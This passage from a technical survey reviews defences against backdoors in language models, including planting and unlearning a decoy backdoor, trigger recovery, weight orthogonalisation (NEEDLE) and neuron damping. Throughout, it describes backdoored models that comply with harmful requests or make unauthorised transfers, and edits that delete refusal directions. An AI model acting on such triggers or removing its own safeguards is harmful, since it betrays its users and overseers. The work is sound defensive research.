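Abbas and colleagues then attacked the models by deleting the refusal direction at every layer and token. They computed this direction for each model from the average difference between its layer 14 activations on harmful and harmless requests. The direction from the LAT model lowered refusals the most in all three models. After they deleted each model's own direction, the LAT model refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, the original refused 20.4%, and the model trained on perturbed embeddings refused 38.1%.

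The paper describes the LAT model as notably worse than the original on this test, but a gap of 3.5 points on 520 requests could easily be chance, and the published confidence intervals overlap. The advantage of training on perturbed embeddings is much too large to be chance. When all three models were tested against the same direction, the LAT model was the most robust, though Abbas and colleagues call this improvement marginal.

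Their explanation is that training under perturbations gives the model a more complete representation of refusal. In other words, a signal has to be strong and consistent to survive noise, which also makes it easy to find by averaging. An attacker who has the weights can then find and delete it, but the clearer direction doesn't help an attacker who can only send prompts, because they can't delete anything.

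The study covers only untargeted LAT on one model and one layer, and it includes no backdoors, so it leaves open whether targeted LAT or BEEAR has the same effect. BEEAR seems likely to, since it trains the model to refuse under one shared perturbation. Someone defending an open-weight model with either method should repeat the deletion test before release.

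## Defending against an unknown backdoor by planting and unlearning another

BEEAR and latent adversarial training search a model's activations because the defender has no triggered prompts to train on. A defender can also get triggered prompts by planting a second backdoor, the defender's backdoor, in the suspect model with a trigger they choose. The defender then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also disable the hidden backdoor.

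Unlearning the planted backdoor could also weaken the hidden one in two ways. The two may use some of the same computation from the start, such as the late computation that switches a model from refusing to complying, so that damage to one damages the other. This requires the backdoors to make the model do similar things. Planting may instead overwrite the hidden backdoor, but only if the defender plants second. The hidden trigger would then set off the defender's response, and the later unlearning would correct both.

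### Do backdoors share machinery?

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, trained pairs of jailbreak backdoors into the same model and compared how each trigger t changed the activations at layer l:

shift of t at layer l = average over prompts x of h(x with t) − h(x)

They averaged the last-token activations over 50 prompts and computed the cosine similarity between the two triggers' shifts. For triggers of the same kind (two odd strings, two literary styles or two sentence patterns), the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different kinds, it was still 0.6 to 0.8. BEEAR's plots had shown that one trigger shifts different prompts in roughly the same direction, and here different triggers also shift them in roughly the same direction.

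Both triggers make the model comply with a harmful request, so their late activations might look alike only because the model is about to write similar text. Iwahana and colleagues tested this in two ways. On the 4 of 99 prompts where the two triggers produced clearly different answers, the activation shifts were still similar. On 16 prompts where an ordinary jailbreak suffix produced nearly the same answer as the triggers, the triggers' shifts resembled each other more than they resembled the suffix's shift. The samples are tiny, and the researchers treat the first check as supporting evidence only. They also planted both backdoors in the same training run, which may have encouraged the model to use one mechanism for both, so a backdoor planted earlier by someone else might be less similar.

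Some triggers seem to work through components that the model also needs for ordinary text. Each layer has several attention heads, which read information from selected earlier positions. In February 2026 Lasnier and others studied Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers had planted language-switching triggers during pretraining. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that the heads the triggers activate largely overlap with those that normally encode the output language. Two language-switching backdoors would then share some heads, but a defender who deleted those heads would presumably damage the model's ordinary French.

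Evidence for overwriting comes from *Backdoor Collapse* by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025). They took a Qwen2.5-7B model with the hidden trigger "Current year 2024", planted two more triggers, and disabled attention heads one at a time by making each head attend equally to all earlier positions. In the most sensitive layers, disabling a single head lowered the ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the head and the trigger. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or a share of the starting rate. The hidden trigger's average drop was 40.2% by either measure, because it had worked on 100% of triggered prompts.

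Before planting, the hidden trigger depended most on heads in layer 18. Afterwards it depended on layer 4, where the planted triggers also had their critical heads, and disabling one head there lowered the hidden trigger's ASR by 93.6% on average. Similarly, in the model with the "CalatheaOrnata" trigger, the critical layers moved from 5 and 11 to 4, 6 and 7. Planting therefore moved the hidden backdoor to the same place as the planted ones.

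### The procedure

The defender chooses a trigger and a response, plants the backdoor, checks that it works, and then unlearns it. Three studies did this after the attacker had finished, but they made rather different choices.

| | Iwahana and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | The word "BadMagic" | Two phrases, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi" | A place, network address, language or formal style |
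| Planted response | Compliance with a harmful request | "What can I say" | An unauthorised tool action, such as deleting a file |
| Planting data | 200 triggered harmful requests with harmful answers, 200 untriggered ones with refusals | Triggered and clean examples | Triggered and ordinary agent tasks in equal numbers |
| Unlearning data | 200 triggered harmful requests with refusals | Triggered and clean examples, all with correct answers | Triggered tasks with harmless replies |

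The form of the trigger seems to matter little. When Iwahana and colleagues replaced "BadMagic" with a biblical style or a sentence pattern, the hidden backdoor's ASR still ended at about 6% or lower in every test.

Choosing the planted backdoor's response is harder. To use mechanisms shared with a jailbreak backdoor, the defender has to train the model to answer harmful requests temporarily, which makes it dangerous until the planted backdoor is unlearned. A neutral sentence like the one Lin and colleagues used is safer, but the defense then relies more on overwriting.

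To strengthen the overwriting, Lin and colleagues added a clustering term to the planting loss. For each triggered example i with final-layer activation hᵢ,

clustering loss = average of ‖hᵢ − mean for its own trigger‖² + average of ‖hᵢ − mean for the other trigger‖²

summed over the two planted triggers. The total loss is the prediction error plus α times this term, where α is a power of ten that brings the two to about the same size. The term acts only on the planted triggers. Lin and colleagues expect these triggers to form one dominant region of activation space that draws in the hidden trigger too. They say overwriting was incomplete without the term but give no figures for the difference.

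Planting a backdoor can easily fail or severely damage the model's ordinary performance. When Huang and colleagues adjusted all the weights of Qwen3-8B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, none of seven test backdoors worked. At their default rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, all seven worked, but two of the models completed only 0% to 4% of ordinary tasks. The next lower and next higher rates both preserved far more ability in those two models. A defender should therefore try several rates and measure both the planted trigger's ASR and ordinary performance before unlearning the planted backdoor.

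For the unlearning step, Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of reply to a triggered prompt. In the first, the model completes the user's task as if the trigger were absent. In the second, it says it has seen the trigger, declines the unauthorised action and then continues the task.

Someone training a model on untrusted data can also mix the planted examples into that data, so that both backdoors form together, and then run the unlearning step. Iwahana and colleagues tested both versions. With LoRA on an already backdoored model, planting and unlearning took a total of under nine minutes on one GPU.

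### Results on chat models

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with a hidden jailbreak backdoor. Each cell shows the ASR on 99 triggered harmful requests, followed by the MT-Bench score for helpfulness. "Refusal training" is fine-tuning on refusals of harmful requests, without planting another backdoor.

| Hidden trigger | Untreated | Refusal training | CROW | BEEAR | Planted and unlearned |
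|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% / 5.30 | 57.6% / 5.40 | 75.8% / 5.16 | 8.1% / 1.59 | 1.0% / 5.44 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% / 5.21 | 87.9% / 5.44 | 90.9% / 5.31 | 58.6% / 4.74 | 7.1% / 5.42 |
| Sentence pattern | 77.8% / 5.04 | 24.2% / 5.32 | 76.8% / 4.89 | 16.2% / 4.56 | 2.0% / 5.19 |

On Qwen2.5-7B the same procedure left the ASR at 3.0% or less and hardly changed helpfulness. On Mistral-7B it left the ASR at 1.0% or less, but the MT-Bench score fell by about half a point. When the researchers mixed the planted examples into the poisoned training data, unlearning one planted trigger also disabled three hidden backdoors in the same model. That version also worked on the 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models.

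The comparison is probably unfair to CROW and BEEAR, because Iwahana and colleagues mostly kept default settings, and a BEEAR run that cuts helpfulness to 1.59 out of ten has clearly gone wrong. The comparison with refusal training matters more. Refusal training used the same kind of answers and did much worse, but its prompts contained no trigger, so some of the benefit of planting and unlearning may come from practice at refusing requests with an odd word in them. Separating that from the effect of planting would require a run that does the unlearning step without planting first.

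This may matter for the random string. Before anyone planted "BadMagic", it already made the backdoored Llama comply with 33.3% of harmful requests, compared with 5.1% without a trigger. It was a weak substitute for the hidden trigger, so training against it partly attacked the hidden backdoor directly. In the models with style and sentence-pattern backdoors, "BadMagic" raised compliance much less or hardly at all, so this overlap can't explain those results.

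Part of the high ASR for Shakespearean style may have nothing to do with a backdoor. Llama models with no biblical-style backdoor failed to refuse 82% to 86% of harmful requests rewritten in biblical style, possibly because the small, old language model that did the rewriting disguised the requests. The repaired models refused nearly every harmful request without a trigger, but Iwahana and colleagues did not test whether these models had also begun to refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

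Lin and colleagues mostly studied a milder hidden behaviour, in which the trigger makes the model write "Aha" before it labels a film review as positive or negative. The figures here are averages over three triggers: a single word, a phrase and a long passage.

| Model | ASR untreated | ASR, clean fine-tuning | ASR, planted and unlearned | Accuracy without trigger, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
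| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% | 93.5%, 94.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 95.1%, 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% | 94.3%, 94.4% |

The method also largely preserved average MMLU scores. Against backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback or direct weight edits, it left an ASR between 0% and 8.25%. It was less effective against a hidden sentence pattern that unlocked harmful answers, where 23.1% of attacks still succeeded.

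### Where transfer between backdoors is weak

Iwahana and colleagues also planted a backdoor with a different purpose from the hidden one. The planted trigger made the model begin its reply to a harmless request with "You are stupid", while the hidden trigger made it give harmful answers. Unlearning almost eliminated the planted backdoor from all three models, but the hidden one's ASR fell only from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen. On Mistral, the hidden backdoor's ASR rose from 82.8% to 83.8%.

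This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' success using a neutral sentence that had nothing in common with harmful answers. The order of planting may explain the difference. In the failed test, both backdoors formed during one training run, so the defender's could not overwrite an existing one, whereas Lin and colleagues planted theirs second. No one has repeated the mismatched test on a finished model, so a defender can't assume that overwriting would make a mismatched backdoor work.

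Bouger and colleagues show in the most detail which backdoors affect each other. They trained eight backdoors into each of four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, and added six to each of two Gaperon models that already had two from pretraining. Every trigger was three uncommon words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The behaviours were switching to French or German, writing something positive or negative, writing in capitals or lower case, and saying "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

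They then unlearned one backdoor at a time in 20 training steps. About 1% of the training texts, or roughly ten per step, contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results.

In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German, capitals or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but unlearning "BOB" hardly affected it. In all the models, unlearning other kinds of backdoor left the ASR of the two fixed-sentence backdoors near 100%, although unlearning either fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than backdoors based on a change of language or style.

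To explain the pattern, they measured how much each unlearning run changed the output of every attention head and feed-forward part on prompts containing trigger b. They then compared the run that unlearned another backdoor, b′, with the run that unlearned b itself:

distance(b′, b) = sum over components c of |change in c from unlearning b′ − change in c from unlearning b|

The smaller this distance, the less of backdoor b remained. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was about 0.88 to 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relationship looked like a threshold, with the ASR staying high until the distance shrank to a certain point and then dropping sharply.

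The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools successive steps of each training run, and in a successful run both numbers fall as training goes on. Computing the distance also requires the hidden trigger, so a defender can't use it to choose what to plant. A small check by Huang and colleagues suggests the opposite relationship. In eight of their models, they compared the 10,000 neurons that each backdoor changed most. The overlap averaged 62% in the two cases where the first backdoor survived a second planting, and 58% in the three where it disappeared.

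The similarity of the triggers may also explain some of the transfer, since a model could have learned to ignore any run of three strange words. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, unlearning the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. They tested only this pair, which was not among the stronger pairs with the original triggers.

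The Gaperon models come closest to the situation of a real defender, because other people had planted their French and German triggers during pretraining. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, reduced the ASR of both triggers. They propose planting backdoors in order to remove unknown ones, but they didn't test a full defence. After unlearning, the models scored within about two points of the control on standard tests. Performance fell more during their planting step, when MMLU accuracy for Qwen3-8B dropped from 74.7% to 70.0%. They attribute this to the extra training text and not to the backdoors.

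### Agents with two backdoors

Huang and colleagues ran the largest test of planting and unlearning, on tool-using agents built from Qwen3-8B. Each hidden backdoor paired one of nine triggers with one of seven actions, such as deleting a folder, changing a password or emailing an outsider. They planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, and then unlearned it.

The researchers trained every backdoored model to write a recognition phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!", before it acted. This let them measure separately whether the model detected the trigger and whether it carried out the attack.

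Of 115 attempts, planting failed in 15. In the other 100, the second planting alone had these effects on the hidden backdoor:

- in 56 it was erased
- in 19 it was rerouted, meaning that the model still announced the trigger but no longer carried out the original action
- in 10 it partly survived
- in 15 it persisted.

Because exactly 100 plantings worked, these counts are also percentages.

The labels "rerouted" and "erased" don't always match what the model did. The hidden trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 rerouted cases. In most of the other 11, the model announced the trigger but then usually took neither the defender's action nor the attacker's. In a few of the 56 erased cases, the recognition phrase was gone but the hidden trigger still set off the defender's action.

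Stopping after planting is risky because the attacker's trigger may now set off the planted action. Huang and colleagues planted actions from the same list as the attacks, so a rerouted trigger could make the agent send out a file instead of transferring money. In practice, a defender should plant a harmless action.

When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two places, the original attack never persisted. This may be partly an artefact of the experiment. All language triggers shared one recognition phrase, as did all place triggers, so the second planting had an existing link to overwrite, which an attacker wouldn't provide.

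The table shows how often the hidden backdoors were cleared at each stage. After unlearning, "cleared" means an ASR below 5%.

| Treatment | Hidden backdoors cleared |
|---|---|
| One hidden backdoor, planting only | 56 of 100 |
| One hidden backdoor, planting, then unlearning with ordinary replies | 21 of 22 |
| One hidden backdoor, planting, then unlearning with "announce and decline" replies | 14 of 18 |
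| Two to four hidden backdoors, planting only | 28 of 78 |
| Two to four hidden backdoors, planting, then unlearning the planted one | 19 of 21 |
| Two to four hidden backdoors, unlearning one of them directly | 52 of 60 others |

The unlearning step looks very effective, but in many of the 40 runs with one hidden backdoor, planting the second backdoor had already stopped the original attack. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that unlearning works when the original attack survives planting. Utility fell by about four points after unlearning with ordinary replies.

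It's also unclear how much of the 56% comes from planting the second trigger. Huang and colleagues didn't compare their results with a backdoored agent given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning without one. Bouger and colleagues' control suggests that such training would do little, but Kandpal and colleagues' GPT-Neo experiments suggest that it might do a lot.

An attacker can make the defence harder by planting several backdoors at once. The defender's planting then erased only 36% of them, though much of the increase in survival came from backdoors that were rerouted or only partly worked. Even when the defender already knew one of the attacker's triggers (last row of the table), 8 of the 60 other backdoors survived. The network-address trigger was the least useful to know. In one model, unlearning it left a French-language trigger for sending money working 100% of the time.

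Durability also seemed to depend on which model wrote the attacker's training examples. Huang and colleagues took the five backdoors in one group of tasks that had best survived the second planting and rebuilt their training examples with Qwen3.7-Max instead of Kimi-K2.5. The rebuilt backdoors worked just as well at first, but the second planting erased four of them. With only five cases, this is only a tendency, though the attempts to replicate *Sleeper Agents* also suggested that the planting recipe matters.

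In Huang and colleagues' experiments, transfer occurred even though the hidden and planted actions always differed, a mismatch that had prevented it for Iwahana and colleagues. This is possibly because all of Huang and colleagues' backdoors followed the same script, in which the model detected something about the user, announced it, ran a fixed task and resumed its work. The agents may have learned that script once and attached several triggers to it. If so, transfer could be weaker for an attacker's backdoor with a different structure.

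### A network address and a money transfer

One of these agents handled banking tasks for a customer. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, recorded the user's name, location and network address. The attacker's training examples taught the agent to respond to an address beginning 172.29 with "Trigger subnet detected!", then transfer money, and then carry out the user's actual request. In testing, it made the transfer in all 80 runs with the trigger and in none without it. It still completed 11 of 16 ordinary banking tasks, so a customer would have had little reason to suspect it.

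The defender in this example knew none of that. They planted a backdoor that copied a file out of the system when the user wrote in formal, bureaucratic language, then made the agent unlearn it. The planted backdoor had a different trigger and action from the unknown one, and involved everyday tasks outside banking. After the unlearning, the agent replied normally even when the network address began with 172.29.

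Huang and colleagues looked inside the model with a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that the activations at each layer are pushing the model to write:

word scores at layer l = U · Jₗ · hₗ

Here hₗ is the activation vector at layer l, Jₗ describes how a small change at that layer affects the final layer on average, and U converts final-layer activations into a score for every token. They computed these scores where the reply begins and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens at each layer.

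When the backdoored agent was given the trigger address, words connected with the trigger dominated from layer 24 through layer 35, the final layer. When it was given a harmless address, those words were still prominent until the final layer, where words from the ordinary reply replaced them. When the treated agent was given the trigger address, words from the ordinary reply ranked highest through the last layers, but some trigger words remained in the top ten at intermediate layers.

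Huang and colleagues describe these remnants as traces of awareness of the backdoor, but the reading for the harmless address makes that doubtful. If trigger words appear when there is no trigger, they may only reflect a phrase the model had learned to represent at the start of every reply. Showing that the treated agent still detects the trigger address would require comparing its readings for triggered and harmless addresses, preferably alongside those of a model that never had the backdoor. The published example gives only the triggered reading. The researchers also computed Jₗ from 64 to 160 backdoor and clean-up examples, whereas the original method uses about 1,000 general texts, and this may have made trigger words more visible.

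### Recognition without execution

The agents' behaviour gives stronger evidence that a model can recognise a trigger without carrying out its action. After training with "announce and decline" replies, all three models still announced the planted trigger every time, and none carried out its action. Because the models were trained to do this, the result shows that recognition and execution can be separated, not that they separate without such training. The rerouted cases are more informative, because those models still recognised the hidden trigger but dropped its action without being trained to do so.

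A model with an ASR of zero may therefore process the trigger as ordinary text, detect it and do nothing, or detect it and do something the tester wasn't looking for. A tester who knows the trigger should read the whole reply and the list of tool calls, not just check for the original attack. This check is impossible without knowing the trigger, and the output of an attacker's model will rarely show that it has detected one.

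A model may still recognize the trigger after the backdoor has been removed. But recognition is half of a backdoor, and a little bad training data might be enough to link the trigger to an action again. Huang and colleagues did not test this by re-poisoning the model.

Ordinary replies look like the better choice for the unlearning step. They don't train the model to keep detecting a trigger, and they removed 21 of 22 hidden backdoors, compared with 14 of 18 for the alternative, although the difference could be due to chance. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender who can't guess the attacker's purpose could plant several backdoors with different behaviours and unlearn them together. They did not test this, and they warn that it could make the model less useful.

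No one has yet tested the method against an attacker who designs a backdoor to resist it. Bouger and colleagues point out that such an attacker could aim for activation changes far from those that common unlearning runs produce. The fixed sentences that persisted in their experiments suggest that this may not be difficult.

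## Cutting a known backdoor out of the weights

A defender who knows the trigger can run the same prompts with and without it, compare the activations, and edit the weights that produce the difference. They can also train the model to behave the same way on both versions of each prompt.

### Recovering the trigger

Sometimes a user's report of bad behaviour reveals the trigger. Otherwise the defender has to reconstruct it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with a search that starts from a string of three exclamation marks in front of a set of harmful requests. For each position in the string, the search uses the model's gradients to list replacement tokens that should make the model's output more like its usual output on harmless requests. It tries a batch of random replacements from these lists, keeps the best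 one, and repeats. If the final string makes the model answer enough of the harmful requests, the method accepts it as a trigger.

Most of the found strings were gibberish and looked nothing like the planted triggers, but they worked about as well. Averaged over four backdoors in Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 80.3% with the found strings and 82.4% with the planted triggers. The search is adapted from GCG, a method for finding strings that jailbreak ordinary models, so some of the strings may exploit a general weakness rather than the backdoor. Running the same search on a clean model would help show whether they do. Li and colleagues also accepted a string only if it reached 90% of the planted trigger's ASR, a threshold that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute.

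Another option is to wait until someone uses the trigger. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, do this for models that start from an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many positions at once. Because these models can also fill in a blank in the prompt, the researchers' method, UNMASK, can test each token of an incoming prompt in two ways. It blanks the token and measures how much the predicted answer changes, which is the token's influence. It also compares the probability c that the model gives the token when it sees the rest of the prompt with the probability m when the whole prompt is blank:

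suspicion = influence × m / (m + c)

Suppose a token has probability 0.004 in a blank prompt and 0.001 in its actual context. The fraction is 0.8, so the token keeps most of its influence score. If the context raised the probability to 0.2, the fraction would be about 0.02. So the final score is high only for a token that strongly affects the answer and doesn't fit its surroundings.

UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, compared with 54.8% for the best method adapted from other models. The most suspicious token was the trigger over 99% of the time. UNMASK also did well on most multi-token triggers, but when the trigger is a writing style, there is no particular token to find. Ordinary language models write from left to right and can't fill in a blank in the prompt so directly, so the detector would need substantial changes to work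 on them.

### From a direction to a weight edit

A defender who knows the trigger can take the difference between the model's mean activations with and without it, then scale that difference to length one to get a direction d. Deleting each activation's component along d requires extra code whenever the model runs. The defender can instead build a similar edit into the weights.

Each attention or feed-forward part of a layer finishes by multiplying an internal vector z by an output matrix W and adding the result to the residual stream. The defender replaces W with

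W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix. Since d has length one, dᵀW′z = dᵀWz − dᵀWz = 0 for every z, so that part of the layer can no longer write anything along d. Researchers call this weight orthogonalisation. Arditi and colleagues had already used it on the refusal direction.

For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a layer is about to add h = (1, 2, 3), the component of h along d is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × d = (1.32, 1.76, 0) from h leaves (−0.32, 0.24, 3), whose component along d is zero. The third number doesn't change because d's third number is zero.

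Editing the weights is slightly weaker than deleting the component from the activations. It stops the edited layers from adding to the residual stream along d, but it doesn't remove what earlier layers added there.

The idea of repairing a backdoored language model by editing its inner parts goes back to Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They trained three-layer toy models on lists of positive and negative words, with a positive trigger word that made the model switch to negative ones. When they replaced the output of any one feed-forward part with its average, the trigger stopped producing negative words. They then replaced whole parts with small matrices built from a few main directions of that part's activations:

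replacement output = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·h)aᵣ

The a's are the directions, and the σ's are strengths that the researchers set by hand to turn the backdoor up or down. Newer methods keep most of each layer's computation and remove only the part connected with the trigger.

### NEEDLE and the refusal subspace

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, apply weight orthogonalisation to chat models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Their method, NEEDLE, requires the trigger and the rule for inserting it, but no clean copy of the model or poisoned data. They run 100 prompts with and without the trigger and, at each layer, average the activations over all reply tokens. They subtract the average without the trigger from the average with it, remove any part of the difference that lies along that no-trigger average, and scale the result to length one.

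One of the tested backdoors made Gemma-3-4B answer "You are stupid!" to any request containing "BadMagic". Weight orthogonalisation reduced the attack success rate to 5.5% when the direction was averaged over all the reply tokens, but left it at 100% when the direction came only from the last token of the prompt.

However, this plain version of the edit also made Gemma less safe. The share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points, probably because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse. Checking only the main refusal direction can understate this overlap. For the insult backdoor, its cosine similarity with the backdoor direction was only 0.11 in Gemma. Kim and colleagues then applied singular value decomposition to 100 pairs of replies to harmful requests, one refusing and one complying, to find three more directions along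 which the paired replies differed. The backdoor direction's similarity with the space spanned by all four directions, the refusal subspace, was 0.40. On Qwen3-4B, the two similarities were 0.29 and 0.59.

The three extra directions also affect behaviour. Deleting them at one layer cut Gemma's refusal rate from 95.3% to 26.6% on requests it had mostly refused. Deleting the main refusal direction cut the rate only to 48.4%. Random deletions of the same size as the three-direction deletion left it between 64% and 74%.

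NEEDLE therefore removes the backdoor direction without changing what the layer writes into the refusal subspace. If the columns of R are the four refusal directions,

u = d − RRᵀd

W′ = W − u(dᵀW) / ‖u‖².

The vector u is the part of d orthogonal to the refusal subspace. Every change is along u, so the output's component in that subspace stays the same. Dividing by ‖u‖² scales the change so that the component along d becomes zero. Without R, u equals d and the formula reduces to (I − ddᵀ)W.

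Suppose the example above has a single refusal direction, (1, 0, 0). Then u = (0, 0.8, 0), and the edit turns (1, 2, 3) into (1, −0.75, 3). The component along d is now 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the first number is unchanged, but the vector moves by 2.75 instead of 2.2. The more d overlaps with the refusal direction, the larger the edit has to be.

Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 in order. Because editing one layer changes the input to the next, they also adjust each feed-forward matrix to bring the model's activations in the refusal subspace back towards their original values. They fit this adjustment by regression, so the method involves no gradient training.

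On the insult backdoor in Gemma, protecting only the main refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful answers from 14.0 to 11.6 points, and protecting all four directions reduced it to 6.7. The adjustment between layers reduced it further to 5.8, but that difference amounts to about seven of the 749 test requests and could be chance. Editing every layer removed the backdoor completely and limited the rise to 2.1 points, but the model lost 4% of its score on ordinary tests, compared with 0.2% for the standard version.

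### NEEDLE against other defences

The main comparison covers six backdoors in each of two models. The planted behaviours were the insult, a fixed refusal of harmless requests, and a fake secret key inserted into code. Each behaviour was paired with two kinds of trigger, "BadMagic" and a sentence giving the current year. The figures are averages over the six.

The KL divergence compares the model's predictions on clean prompts before and after the defence. Ability lost is the relative drop in scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following, so a negative figure is a gain. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully.

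| Model and method | ASR | KL divergence | Ability lost | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, untreated | 99.5% | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.03 | 0.5% | +4.0 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | 0.54 | −0.8% | +1.4 |
| Fine-tuning with trigger inserted | 29.4% | 0.50 | −0.7% | +6.0 |
| CROW | 5.0% | 0.64 | 14.8% | +19.8 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 0.73 | −1.6% | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, untreated | 99.1% | – | – | – |
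| NEEDLE | 5.0% | 0.11 | 0.7% | −3.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 65.4% | 0.57 | −2.0% | −2.4 |
| Fine-tuning with trigger inserted | 29.6% | 0.55 | −1.9% | +3.4 |
| CROW | 63.3% | 0.38 | 4.5% | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 27.8% | 0.69 | −3.9% | +1.4 |

BD-VAX trains several clean and deliberately backdoored variants of the model, compares their weights to find suspicious components, and then fine-tunes. Like CROW and clean fine-tuning, it doesn't use the trigger. Since NEEDLE does, the fair comparison is with fine-tuning that inserts the known trigger into 100 ordinary prompts and trains on the normal answers.

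This rival's average ASR of nearly 30% comes almost entirely from the code backdoors, where it left an ASR of 84% to 91.5%. On the other eight backdoors it left at most 1%, while NEEDLE left up to 15.5%. The rival probably failed on code because of the data it was trained on. The code backdoors fire only on coding requests, and the attacker's training data had already taught the model to answer other triggered requests normally. Kim and colleagues trained the rival on general instructions with the trigger added, which could teach the model little about triggered coding requests, whereas they estimated NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts. The rival might have done much better if it had been trained on triggered coding requests.

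The evidence that NEEDLE disturbs the model less is stronger. Its KL divergence on clean prompts was lower than every rival's on both models. On the fixed-refusal backdoors, fine-tuning with the trigger inserted raised harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, while NEEDLE raised them by 2 to 9. Training the model not to refuse presumably carried over to requests it should refuse. On the insult backdoors, though, the same fine-tuning was safer than NEEDLE on Gemma. NEEDLE appeared to make Qwen safer, but only because harmful answers fell by 28.5 points on one backdoor. On the other five, they rose by an average of 1.2 points.

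On Qwen, CROW left refusal backdoors working more than 92% of the time. Its settings may have hurt its performance, because Kim and colleagues used the lower of its developers' two consistency weights, 5.5, even against these backdoors.

NEEDLE also worked against the insult backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma (ASR 0.5%) and in 4-billion-parameter models backdoored by training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter (ASR 2% and 5%).

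It's less clear what the edit removes. When Kim and colleagues converted the backdoor directions into words, the insult direction gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the code direction gave "KEY" and "SECRET", along with pieces of the trigger. The edit may work partly by making the planted words hard for the model to write, and a test that searches replies for those words would count that as success. The edit seems to do more than this, since the triggered activations returned to their normal position along the backdoor direction. But the trigger still shifted Gemma's activations slightly within the refusal subspace after the edit.

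### Damping neurons

The trigger search by Li and colleagues is the first half of a method called DeCNIP. In the second half, they look for individual neurons that react to the trigger. A neuron here is one entry in the vectors inside a feed-forward part. They compare each neuron's average activation on triggered harmful requests with its normal level, the average over harmless requests and untriggered harmful ones.

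The method flags a neuron if the trigger raises its activation by both a fixed amount and a fixed proportion. For Llama-2-7B the thresholds were 1 and 25%, so a neuron that went from 2.0 to 3.2 would qualify. In some matrices, the method also flags neurons whose activation changes sign. It then multiplies the flagged neurons' weights by a small factor, which weakens the neurons without deleting them. On average this affected 0.1% of the neurons.

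Across five models and four kinds of backdoor that made the models give harmful answers, the average ASR fell from 65.2% to 2.9% when tested with the reconstructed triggers and to 2.5% with the original ones. The second figure matters because an attacker will use the original trigger, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers used the reconstructed or the original triggers to choose the neurons for that test. The models kept an average of 97% of their performance on chat and coding tests. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, the ASR fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

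Much of DeCNIP's lead over ordinary safety fine-tuning comes from the two Llama models, where fine-tuning left the ASR above 50%. On the other three models, fine-tuning left an ASR of only 1% to 3%, which brought its average across all five to 22.6%. On Gemma-2-9B, it beat DeCNIP on the reconstructed triggers, with an ASR of 2.1% compared with 4.4%. The paper gives the damping factor as 0.1 in one place and 0.01 in another. Anyone reusing the method should test several values, because very low ones badly damaged the model's ordinary abilities.

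### Training the model to ignore the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can try to reverse the attacker's training by raising the model's loss on the planted answer. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can fail in a text classifier. A step that raises the loss lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises the score of every other class k in proportion to pₖ, the probability the classifier gives that class.

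Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier assign a probability of 0.90 to "Sports", 0.06 to "Business", and 0.02 each to "World" and "Science". The step raises "Business" three times as much as "World" or "Science", whatever the article is about. Repeated steps can turn a "Sports" trigger into a "Business" trigger, which researchers call trigger shifting. The original attack success rate would fall to zero even though the trigger still changes the output, so a tester also has to measure accuracy on triggered inputs.

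Trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning (TICU) trains on pairs of the same text x with and without the trigger t:

loss = classification error on x + λ₁ × difference in predictions + λ₂ × [1 − cos(h(x), h(x with t))] + λ₃ × distance from the original weights

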